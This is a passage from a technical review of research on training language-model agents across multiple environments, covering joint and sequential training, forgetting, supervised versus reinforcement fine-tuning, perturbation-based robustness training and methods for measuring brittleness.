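Harnesses change how an agent does a task, while separate environments require different skills, so training on several environments might reduce performance more than training on several harnesses. Xi and colleagues trained a model on all five of their environments together, but they plot its scores without giving the numbers. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives full results for a 14B Qwen2.5 model and a different set of five environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, and tasks that use a database, a knowledge graph and an operating system. The figures are success rates, and the third row averages the four models that were each trained on one of the other environments.

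| Model | ALFWorld | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 27.2 |
| Each environment's own specialist | 89.7 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 39.8 | 60.3 | 67.2 |
| Specialists from the other four | 2.6 | 55.9 | 26.1 | 39.3 | 18.4 | 28.5 |
| One model trained on all five | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

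On average, the single model did no worse than the specialists. It scored nearly 2 points below them on the database and WebShop, and at or above them in the other three environments. Zhang and colleagues give the specialists' average as 67.8 because they take the best specialist score in each column, and the database specialist beat the operating-system specialist on operating-system tasks. With either way of averaging, the difference is too small to count as a loss in performance. These final scores don't show how much extra computing the broader training took.

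Narrow training also weakened some of the model's existing skills. The original model solved 8.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, but the WebShop specialist solved none and the database specialist almost none. On the knowledge-graph tasks, every specialist trained in another environment did worse than the original model.

Joint training needed adjustments to work this well, because tasks differ in length and difficulty, and a model can improve quickly in one environment and hardly at all in another. Zhang and colleagues sampled every environment equally often and rescaled the advantages within each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a separate comparison, leaving out this rescaling lowered the average from 65.0 to 59.4. Without it, a designer might have wrongly concluded that training in several environments in itself lowers performance.

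A single model trained on a mix of environments can fall further behind specialists when it has to work from images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, built text and image versions of the same set of environments. Specialists averaged 70.4 per cent on the text version, and a single mixed model averaged 69.5. On the image version, the averages were 48.4 and 43.2 per cent.

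The rules and the best actions were the same in both versions, so the larger loss with pictures probably comes from the difficulty of training. Zhu and colleagues compared the changes to the network that training on each environment produced, and found that these were strongly opposed more often when the observations were pictures. They also acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training because their computing budget was limited. Part of the 5-point loss might therefore disappear in a longer run.

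### Training in sequence

Designers may not have every environment at the start, and running several at once takes more engineering. They can instead train the agent in one environment and then the next. This causes severe forgetting in many neural networks, but Xi and colleagues found little. When they trained the 7B model on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for the TextCraft specialist, and its WebShop score fell only slightly, from 86.5 to 86.3.

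That pair is one of the better ones among the 20 ordered pairs, all of which Xi and colleagues ran. Averaged across their published results, the agent scored slightly below the specialists after the second stage, by 2.0 points in its first environment and 2.3 points in its second. Later training lowered scores most in TextCraft, by 5.9 points on average. The worst single result was for an agent trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which scored 13 points below the BabyAI specialist. Xi and colleagues don't report how much repeated runs would differ, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one pair.

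The order of training had larger effects on environments the agent had never trained in. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 16 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order, but 11 points lower on WebShop. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI works as a curriculum, because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little.

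Whether training on BabyAI lowered an agent's WebShop score also depended on what the agent had practised. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI lowered this to 23.0. But an agent already trained on WebShop kept its full WebShop score after training on BabyAI, and one trained first on BabyAI still reached 83.6 after training on WebShop. Direct practice seems to protect or restore a skill better than general ability does.

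Training in all five environments in sequence gave final scores similar to those from joint training, and the order made little difference. Forgetting was more noticeable on ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training in other environments helped least.

A model may forget little during reinforcement fine-tuning because it learns from its own attempts. It was already fairly likely to write these texts, so the updates mostly change how often it uses behaviour it already has. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which fine-tuned models that control robots from images and instructions, also found little forgetting over a sequence of tasks. When the researchers replaced this kind of learning, the models forgot severely. They cite evidence that a model tends to forget more the further it moves from its starting point.

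### Learning from examples when the rules change

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. Supervised fine-tuning takes less compute and is more stable, but has a reputation for producing brittle agents. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models to follow directions through streets, then changed the rules for giving directions from compass points to left and right. In the text-only version, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the new rules from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

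Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of this brittleness to the training examples. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their examples always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the tests gave them new names, such as numbers or letters. They also trained some models with a different set of random words as the names in each example. These are the success rates of a 7B Qwen2.5 model:

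| Training | Original names | New names (three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, fixed names | 98% | 0% in all three |
| Supervised, varied names | 91% | 84 to 92% |
| Supervised, fixed names, with written reasoning | 100% | 22 to 80% |
| Supervised, varied names, with written reasoning | 100% | 97 to 100% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief supervised training | 90% | 55 to 76% |

The first model could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new names. To confirm this, Lin and colleagues gave it prompts with the new names but accepted only the old ones as answers, and it succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The names had never varied in training, so the model had not needed to read them.

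Varying the names fixed this. It lowered the original score by 7 points when the training examples contained only answers, but had no effect on that score when they also contained reasoning. In a card game where the researchers varied the values of the face cards, the score under the original values rose, from 61 to 78 per cent for the answer-only model. Supervised training can therefore also make a model robust to changed rules without lowering its peak performance.

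Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of each model with the highest average score across the tests, including those with changed rules. This favours versions that do well on the new names and may understate the best score on the original ones. A designer should choose the version using a separate set of tasks.

The comparison doesn't show which method keeps more of a model's other skills. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that many studies measure whether fine-tuning damages existing abilities, while others measure whether it teaches new ones that transfer. Lin and colleagues tested variations of the trained task, so a supervised model that did well on them could still have forgotten how to use a search engine. According to *TSRL*, reinforcement learning may not fully recover what a model forgot during earlier supervised training.

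### Choosing environments and tests

The environment where the agent will work, or a close imitation of it, should be the first choice for the training set. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training in that environment improved performance there more than ten times as much as training in a different one. If the agent will face many environments, short training runs in single environments can show which ones raise scores in the others. An environment that lowers scores elsewhere, as BabyAI did, should be combined with environments that lack its unusual features, or with a second version of itself that has those features removed.

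Designers can start by varying the interface, which takes little effort, since Bai and colleagues got most of their gain from three well-chosen harnesses. Adding irrelevant text to a single environment, as in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, takes even less. Designers can also use programs to generate more tools. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) found that performance rose with the number of generated tools and tasks. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 generated environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, though the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

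When a training budget can go towards more environments, more tasks or more attempts at each task, extra attempts are the worst choice. In He and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and coding, 78 per cent of the removable loss remained after a tenfold increase in attempts, compared with 55 per cent for tasks and 39 per cent for environments. With few environments, adding tasks achieved almost nothing. They estimate that adding an environment, such as another app or software project, is the best use of the budget if it costs less than about $40.

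But a larger collection can contain environments that interfere with each other. Zhu and colleagues selected 30 of their 200 image-based environments one at a time, favouring those that required new abilities and avoiding those that duplicated earlier choices or produced opposing updates to the network. With the same amount of compute, a 4B model trained on these 30 scored 21.0 per cent on unseen single-step tasks, compared with 17.6 when trained on all 200 and 17.9 when trained on a random 30. Most of the advantage disappeared when they stopped screening for opposing updates.

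Joint training is the safer default when all the environments are available, provided that the designer samples them evenly and rescales the advantages within each one. Sequential training suits environments that only become available later, but the designer should retest every earlier environment after each stage and avoid ending with one whose interface is unusually helpful. Briefly retraining in an earlier environment may restore a skill that has declined, since the BabyAI agent learned WebShop well.

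Testing requires several kinds of held-out material. Comparing the agent with a specialist on unseen tasks from each training environment measures how much performance the agent loses by training in several environments. Renaming the commands in those tasks, or removing the list of valid actions, shows how much the agent depends on the interface. At least one whole environment should also stay out of training, and it should differ from the training environments in more than its subject. An agent trained on SearchQA gained 18 points on WebShop but lost 10 on ALFWorld, so a test on WebShop alone would have missed the loss. The designer should also run all these tests on the original model, because without its scores they can't tell whether fine-tuning removed a skill or the model never had it.

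## Perturbing the environment during fine-tuning

A designer who can fine-tune a language model in only one environment can still vary that environment, for example by adding irrelevant text, misspelt requests or decoy tools. The experiments so far used small models, but they also tested those models in the unperturbed environment, so they give some idea of any performance lost there by training for robustness.

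### Losses outside the training environment

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, by a team mostly at Meta, began by measuring how much training in one environment lowers a model's performance in others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. They trained with GRPO for 150 steps and ran each experiment three times. Two of the environments were WebShop and ALFWorld, which Xi and colleagues also used. The others were Sokoban, with the puzzle given as a list of coordinates, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where a task might be to test whether a substance conducts electricity.

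The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had nothing to lose there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models that had some skill. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The second had a supervised warm-up, meaning a short period of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Its examples were mostly expert demonstrations in SciWorld, plus some of the first model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the second starting model:

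| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, by about 4 points on average. The first starting model lost more. Training on ALFWorld lowered its WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2, and training on WebShop lowered its ALFWorld score from 25.8 to 10.8.

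Xi and colleagues' specialists, by contrast, gained about 3 points on average in unseen environments. One likely reason for the difference is that the two studies measured change from different starting points. The first model's WebShop skill came from 20 steps of recent training, and the 15.2 per cent that remained is still far above the original Llama model's score. Xi and colleagues measured change from the original model, so they would have counted this result as a gain. They also gave partial credit on WebShop, so a model could score higher there without completing more purchases. But neither difference explains the fall on ALFWorld. The two studies also used different families of models, and nobody has tested which difference matters most.

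Longer training raised the peak score a lot and lowered the other scores a little. Training the second model on Sokoban for 300 steps instead of 150 raised its gain there from 35.7 to 68.4 points, but lowered its average in the other three environments from 22.3 to 21.4 per cent. Extending the SciWorld training to 240 steps also roughly doubled the gain in SciWorld and lowered the average elsewhere from 22.5 to 20.8 per cent.

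### Adding irrelevant text

Scores in other environments held up best after training on SciWorld or Sokoban and worst after training on ALFWorld. Realism doesn't explain this, because the model did better in SciWorld after training on abstract Sokoban puzzles (13.0) than after training on ALFWorld's household chores (10.0), which are much more like laboratory work. The researchers noticed that ALFWorld had the shortest observations, at about 1,600 characters compared with 2,900 to 3,100 in the others, and that WebShop tasks took the fewest steps. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, as they acknowledge, but observation length is easy to change.

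They therefore added text irrelevant to the goal and left the tasks, actions and rewards unchanged. In ALFWorld, they inserted sentences at random places in the observation about objects such as a cracked mug. In WebShop, they added advertisements, trivial product details and products marked as unsuitable. In Sokoban, they listed rubble and broken crates outside the grid and described them as unreachable.

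The researchers recommend adding text until success in the training environment drops significantly. Too little text made no noticeable difference in other environments, and too much made the task hard to learn. For the second starting model, they used about 16 sentences per observation in ALFWorld and eight lines in Sokoban. WebShop needed much less, with one extra detail and one advertisement on each product page and some extra entries among the search results. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of including the added text, which also kept the task from becoming too hard.

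The table gives success rates without and then with added text in training:

| Trained on | Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 82.5 → 78.5 | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| WebShop | 67.0 → 66.0 | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Sokoban | 49.8 → 51.5 | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

The clearest benefit came from adding text to WebShop during training, which raised success on ALFWorld from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent, above the starting model's 21.9. The other eight scores outside the training environment rose by 1.5 points on average, but all stayed below the starting model's. Within the training environment, added text lowered the score by 4 points on ALFWorld and by 1 on WebShop, where training still added 27.7 points, and raised it by almost 2 on Sokoban. The researchers don't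 report how much repeated runs differed, so changes this small could be chance.

With the first starting model, the effects were larger and more mixed. Adding text to ALFWorld training raised success on WebShop from 15.2 to 23.8 per cent but lowered it on Sokoban from 14.0 to 11.2. Adding text to WebShop training raised success on ALFWorld from 10.8 to 17.8 but lowered it on Sokoban from 12.8 to 11.0. The paper reports larger overall improvements for this model than the individual scores imply, so the individual scores are a better guide. According to the paper's list of settings, these runs added text to every attempt, yet scores in the training environments didn't fall.

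The researchers conclude that agents keep their skills better when the environment's observations contain more information. But the benefit could also come from the variety of the added text rather than its length, because the text changed from one observation to the next. Adding the same sentences to every observation would distinguish between the two explanations. A designer can use the method without knowing which is correct.

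### Warm-up examples and written reasoning

Comparing the two starting models gives some evidence on whether a supervised warm-up protects skills during later reinforcement learning. Each cell shows the success rate without added text, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained on | Tested on | In the warm-up examples? | First model (no warm-up) | Second model (warm-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
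| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The model with the warm-up lost less in every environment that the warm-up covered, but more in Sokoban, which the warm-up left out. It lost less even in WebShop, which supplied only about 4 per cent of the warm-up examples. Those examples were a model's own attempts, including the failures. The two models also differed in their earlier reinforcement learning, so the warm-up may not be the only cause. Still, a warm-up should probably include a few examples from every environment that the agent must continue to handle.

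The researchers also trained and tested models that acted without first writing out any reasoning. After Sokoban training, the second model gained 60.7 points on Sokoban without reasoning and 35.7 with it. But without reasoning it scored lower everywhere else, with 9.2 instead of 20.0 on ALFWorld, 25.8 instead of 34.0 on WebShop, and 7.8 instead of 13.0 on SciWorld. The worst case was training on ALFWorld, where leaving out reasoning lowered success on WebShop from 30.5 to 1.0 per cent.

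The apparent trade of robustness for peak performance on Sokoban isn't a general rule. With the first starting model, leaving out reasoning lowered the gain on Sokoban from 36.0 to 23.0 points. In a few cases, such as testing on Sokoban after training on WebShop, models did better in an unseen environment without reasoning.

The researchers suggest that a model which doesn't reason learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that models trained on written reasoning coped better with renamed commands. However, reasoning was off in the tests as well as in training, and a model may be worse at unfamiliar tasks when it can't reason, however it was trained. Testing the starting models without reasoning would show how much of the loss comes from the lack of reasoning during the tests.

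### Training on faulty requests and misleading tools

Zhou and colleagues perturbed the requests and tools in their training examples as well as the wording. Their recipe, ToolRL-DR, changes only the data in an existing recipe, ToolRL, which trains the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. Each example contains a request and a set of tools, and the model has to write the correct tool call. It earns up to 1 point for the format and up to 3 for the right tool and arguments.

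The original training set has 4,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues replaced them with perturbed ones, drawn evenly from 16 kinds of perturbation:

- Four kinds change the wording. They add typing errors to the request, rephrase it, or reword the descriptions of tools or their parameters.
- Six kinds add tools. Five add a decoy with the same name as the right tool, and the sixth adds similar tools that do something else.
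- Six kinds add misleading names or labels about price and speed. For instance, the user asks for the cheapest option, and the name of one tool suggests that it is cheap although its description lists a higher price.

They also trained a model on a version of the set in which about half the examples were unperturbed. Each run took just over nine hours on two GPUs.

The table compares these models with the original Qwen model and with one trained on the unperturbed set. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and each loss is the accuracy on unperturbed tasks minus the accuracy under that group of perturbations. The last column covers errors while a tool is running, such as time-outs. None of the models was trained on these errors.

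| Training examples | Unperturbed accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Loss: wording | Loss: added tools | Loss: misleading labels | Loss: runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.608 | 0.390 | 0.014 | 0.195 | 0.446 | 0.237 |
| Unperturbed | 0.638 | 0.404 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.450 | 0.315 |
| Half perturbed | 0.658 | 0.461 | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.364 | 0.232 |
| All perturbed | 0.643 | 0.463 | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.331 | 0.231 |

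Training on perturbed examples raised perturbed accuracy from 0.404 to 0.463, a clear improvement given a margin of error of 0.016 on each figure. Unperturbed accuracy was about the same with perturbed training (0.643) as without it (0.638), but the margin of error on each is 0.065, so perturbed training could still have lowered it by several points.

### Why the model handled errors it had never seen

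Perturbed training reduced the loss from runtime errors from 0.315 to 0.231, although the training set contained no such errors. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that it made the model more persistent. In each test, the model's first tool call returned an error message, and the model then had one more turn. They sorted the failures by what the model did on that turn:

| Training examples | Failures | Made no second call | Made a wrong call |
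|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 808 | 380 | 428 |
| All perturbed | 702 | 240 | 462 |

The model trained on perturbed examples gave up much less often. Some of its extra attempts were wrong, but enough were right to reduce the total number of failures by 13 per cent.

Perturbed training may have preserved persistence that the model already had instead of teaching it. Before any reinforcement learning, the original model's loss from runtime errors was 0.237, about the same as after perturbed training. Training on unperturbed examples made this loss worse, and perturbing the examples seems mainly to have prevented that. Adding text to WebShop during training similarly preserved a skill that ordinary training eroded.

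Some of the extra persistence would be useless in practice. The tests give full credit for repeating the correct call, which makes sense after a time-out. But they also give credit for repeating it immediately after a message that the user's credentials are invalid, or that the agent has made too many requests in the last minute, when a real service would probably reject the second call too. Accuracy rose from 0.106 to 0.216 after the first message and from 0.070 to 0.191 after the second. These two gains account for over two fifths of the improvement across the six kinds of error.

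Errors may also last longer than one call. When Zhou and colleagues made the time-out recur on up to three calls, the accuracy of the model trained on unperturbed examples fell from 0.477 to 0.146. They don't report this test for the models trained on perturbed examples. They suggest that closing the rest of the gap probably requires training with live errors and a reward for handling them, or a retry rule separate from training.

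### Duplicate names and the share of perturbed examples

Perturbed training didn't help with added tools, even though six of the 16 kinds of perturbation added them. The loss was 0.147 with perturbed training and 0.143 without it. When the decoy had the right tool's name but no description or parameters, accuracy was 0.444 with perturbed training and 0.451 without. Accuracy rose noticeably for only one kind of duplicate, from 0.413 to 0.468, and that increase is within the margin of error.

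Zhou and colleagues think the limit is the model's capacity. The average performance of one 32-billion-parameter model they tested did not drop when tools were added, although other models of that size did worse. For a small model, changing the software so that no two tools share a name is probably better than adding more training examples.

Training helped much more with misleading labels. Zhou and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, each built from 1,881 distinct examples. Training on changed wording and added tools alone raised accuracy under misleading labels slightly, from 0.188 to 0.230, while including misleading labels in the training set raised it to 0.303. Training on the full set of almost 4,000 distinct examples, about twice as many, raised it only slightly further, to 0.312.

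The models trained on half-perturbed and fully perturbed sets had almost the same overall accuracy under perturbation (0.461 and 0.463). Zhou and colleagues point out that wording and misleading labels caused smaller losses when all the examples were perturbed. Part of that difference arises because the half-perturbed model started from a higher unperturbed accuracy. Its accuracy was slightly lower under misleading labels (0.295 against 0.312) and slightly higher under runtime errors (0.426 against 0.412). Perturbing half the examples thus seems to give most of the benefit.

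### Adding noise to the model

So far, the perturbations have changed the environment x in the score J(p, x). Developers may also change the policy p after training, by compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. They can prune it, which removes parts of the network, or quantise it, which stores its weights less precisely. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on WebShop and found that pruning a fifth of the channels in its feed-forward layers lowered its success rate from 57.0 to 2.3 per cent. Feed-forward layers make up much of a language model, and a channel is one of the intermediate values that such a layer computes.

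Their method, SPrPO, trains the model with noise in these channels. At each training step it does the following:

1. Multiply each channel's value by 1 + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Let the noisy model attempt the tasks, and update it with the same noise in place.
3. Run the updated model over those attempts again, and measure how strongly the noise in each channel affects the training objective. Call the square of this sensitivity S.
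4. Set each channel's σ for the next step to ρ·m/√S. Here m is an estimate of how much the model is improving, and ρ is a strength that the designer chooses.

A channel where noise affects the objective twice as strongly as in another gets half as much noise. This is done because an update can improve the model on average but still make it worse under many draws of noise. Wang and colleagues proved that an update improves the model under at least 90 per cent of draws if a lower bound on the average improvement is at least three times the standard deviation between draws. Reducing the noise in sensitive channels makes that standard deviation smaller.

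These are the success rates, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Change to the trained model | WebShop, ordinary training | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, ordinary training | ALFWorld, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 60.0 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Random noise (σ = 0.2) | 18.7 | 30.1 | 65.0 | 75.9 |
| 20% of channels pruned | 2.3 | 12.4 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| Weights stored in 6 bits | 45.2 | 55.7 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
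| Weights stored in 4 bits | 9.6 | 8.2 | 47.8 | 48.1 |

SPrPO made the agents more robust to every change except the 4-bit weights, where it made no clear difference. The unchanged model's score also rose, by 4 points on ALFWorld and 3 on WebShop. The ALFWorld rise was larger than the usual variation between runs, but the WebShop rise is less certain because the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 4.4.

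Each training step took longer than in ordinary training, by 67 per cent on ALFWorld and 78 per cent on WebShop, mostly because of the extra pass over the attempts. Both methods trained for 200 steps, so ordinary training might have scored higher if given the same computing time.

The benefit also depended on how the noise was distributed. When Wang and colleagues gave every channel the same amount of noise, the unchanged model scored only 50.6 on WebShop, over 6 points below ordinary training. They also tried noise chosen to do the most harm, as in worst-case training. Performance collapsed until they cut the noise to a twentieth of its strength, and even then the model scored only 52.3.

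The strength, ρ, also mattered. With ρ = 0.1, SPrPO was about as robust as ordinary training, and with ρ = 0.3 the unchanged model's score fell to 48.3. Of the values tested, only 0.2 improved robustness without lowering that score, so a designer should expect to repeat this search for a new model or task.

In one ALFWorld example, noise made the ordinary agent leave out the markers that the environment requires around each action, so the environment ignored its actions even though they were sensible. Training with noise prevented this in the same task. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether training with noise also helps with reworded instructions or faulty tools, so it is no substitute for varying the environment.

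### Choosing the kind, share and strength

1. List the changes that the agent is likely to meet in use, and include those kinds in training. Of the kinds above, only runtime errors need a live environment.

2. Check that each perturbed task still has the same right answer. The objects that *Paying Less Generalization Tax* added to ALFWorld included knives, and some ALFWorld tasks ask the agent to find knives. A sentence about a knife that isn't really there could mislead the agent in such a task.

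3. Perturb about half of the examples or attempts. If the agent still fails under one important kind of perturbation, try a larger share of that kind first.

4. Start with a small amount and increase it in steps. At each step, measure success on unperturbed tasks in the training environment. When it falls by more than repeated runs usually differ, go back to the previous amount.

5. Train a second model without perturbations for the same number of steps, and test both models and the original one on unperturbed tasks, perturbed tasks and at least one other environment. Comparing the two trained models gives the price of robustness, and the original model's scores show whether perturbed training added a skill or only protected one.

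6. Keep written reasoning on unless peak performance in one fixed environment is all that matters. Even then, test both options, since leaving it out sometimes lowers the peak too.

7. Add noise to the network only if someone will compress the model later, and test the compressed version.

A lower score on unperturbed tasks is the most obvious sign of too much perturbation, unless the model needs more training. Designers should also watch for groups of attempts that all fail, because the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If more perturbation also lowers the score on perturbed tasks, as it did when Wang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.2 to 0.3, the model is losing performance without gaining robustness. Reading some of the agent's attempts can reveal problems that the scores don't show, such as an agent that tries to pick up objects mentioned only in the added text, or one that keeps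 repeating a call after the service rejected its credentials.

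## Testing for brittleness and for lost performance

A brittleness test runs one agent in many environments and compares its scores. A test for performance lost by training for robustness compares two agents, one trained narrowly and one trained on variation, only in the nominal environment. Brittleness tests go wrong mainly when a perturbation changes more than the tester intended. Tests for lost performance usually include too few tasks to detect a loss of a few points.

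### Four measures of robustness

Suppose a tester runs two agents in the nominal environment and in ten perturbed ones, and records these success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Nominal | Ten perturbed environments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80, 80, 76, 76, 72, 72, 64, 60, 40, 20 |
| B | 70 | 68, 68, 66, 66, 64, 64, 62, 62, 60, 60 |

Both agents average 64 per cent under perturbation, but they differ on all four of the usual measures.

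- The absolute drop is the nominal score minus the average perturbed score. It is 16 points for A and 6 for B.
- Retention is the average perturbed score divided by the nominal score, which gives 80 per cent for A and 91 per cent for B.
- The worst-case score is the lowest score in any of the environments, so 20 for A and 60 for B.
- The average of the worst fraction is the mean over the lowest-scoring share of environments. For the worst fifth, it is 30 for A and 60 for B.

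The last measure depends less on a single odd environment than the worst-case score does. It is also what EPOpt maximises in training.

Absolute drop and retention can rank the same results differently, because an agent with a low nominal score has few points to lose. An agent that falls from 20 to 16 per cent loses only 4 points but has the same retention as A. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier language models on two sets of long tasks. On APEX-Agents, which imitates work in banking, consulting and law, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0. On Toolathlon, which uses ordinary software applications, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4. The drop was more than twice as large on APEX-Agents, but the models lost a larger share of their score on Toolathlon. Reports should therefore give both the nominal and perturbed scores.

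*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) caps retention at 100 per cent, so a perturbed score above the nominal one counts as no loss. When scores are noisy, a perfectly robust agent will by chance get some perturbed scores above its nominal score and some below. The cap discards only the gains, so the agent's average retention comes out under 100 per cent.

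### Freeze the agent and repeat the nominal test

The tester should first hold constant everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including its weights, prompt, harness, sampling settings and step limit. Bai and colleagues' narrowly trained agent lost almost 12 points when only its harness changed, so an unnoticed software update halfway through a test could be mistaken for brittleness.

The next step is to run the nominal test several times. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was over 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word. With that much noise, two runs of the same agent would differ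 by more than 4 points about one time in twenty.

Some tasks contribute much more of this noise than others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on a business-software task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36. They ran 15 models five times on each task and found that consistency was low for all of them, including the newest.

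Noise can look like brittleness if the tester perturbs only the tasks that the agent solved in a single nominal run. Suppose an agent has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. On a second attempt, it will fail about 30 per cent of the tasks it solved the first time, even if nothing has changed. The tester should keep all the tasks, or choose them with one set of runs and measure the nominal score with another.

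*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows how repeated runs in an unchanged environment can serve as a control. It measured the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs, first with no changes to the environment and then with cosmetic changes in two of the runs. For a Claude model, the share fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent, a statistically significant drop. For a Kimi model, it was 35.7 per cent without changes and 35.5 per cent with them. The Kimi model solved about half of the tasks on an average run, so it was unreliable, but the cosmetic changes weren't the cause.

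### Vary one factor at a time

The tester then changes a single factor at several strengths, keeping the tasks and random seeds the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERO-MOR* for seven models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They took 40 tasks from LIBERO, a standard test for such models, and applied 22 perturbations at three strengths with five seeds each. Each model made 13,200 perturbed attempts and 200 unperturbed ones.

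The models solved 79 to 97 per cent of the nominal tasks and 40 to 63 per cent of the perturbed ones. Two models that both scored 95.0 on nominal tasks were almost 8 points apart under perturbation. These averages conceal very different patterns, as these retention figures show:

| Model | Perturbation | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Motion blur | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
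| π0.5 | Motion blur | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA | Motion blur | About 68% | About 68% | About 68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Distracting text in the instruction | 0.5% | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The first three rows would have scored about the same in a test with only mild blur. The last row shows complete failure at the mildest setting, although OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its score under other changes to the instruction.

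TBD-VLA's flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model lost about a third of its score at the mildest blur and no more as the blur increased. Any blur may disrupt it, but something else could have differed between the nominal and perturbed runs. A tester can check by running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero. If the score still drops, the software is causing the loss.

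A perturbation can also change the right answer or make the task impossible. In AgentRobustBench, a language model reworded the descriptions of tool parameters, changing one "standard deviation" to a "variance measure". Variance is the square of standard deviation, so an agent that took the new description literally could enter the wrong number.

Xu and colleagues used a second language model to check that each altered task had exactly one change, the same goal and at least one way to succeed. When a perturbation removed necessary information, they added a simulated user who would supply it if the agent asked. For example, they deleted the buyer's share-price multiple from one takeover calculation. The right answer stayed the same, but the agent had to notice that the multiple was missing and ask for it.

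The nominal tasks need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Measured accuracy rose significantly on the corrected set.

### Test combinations and held-out environments

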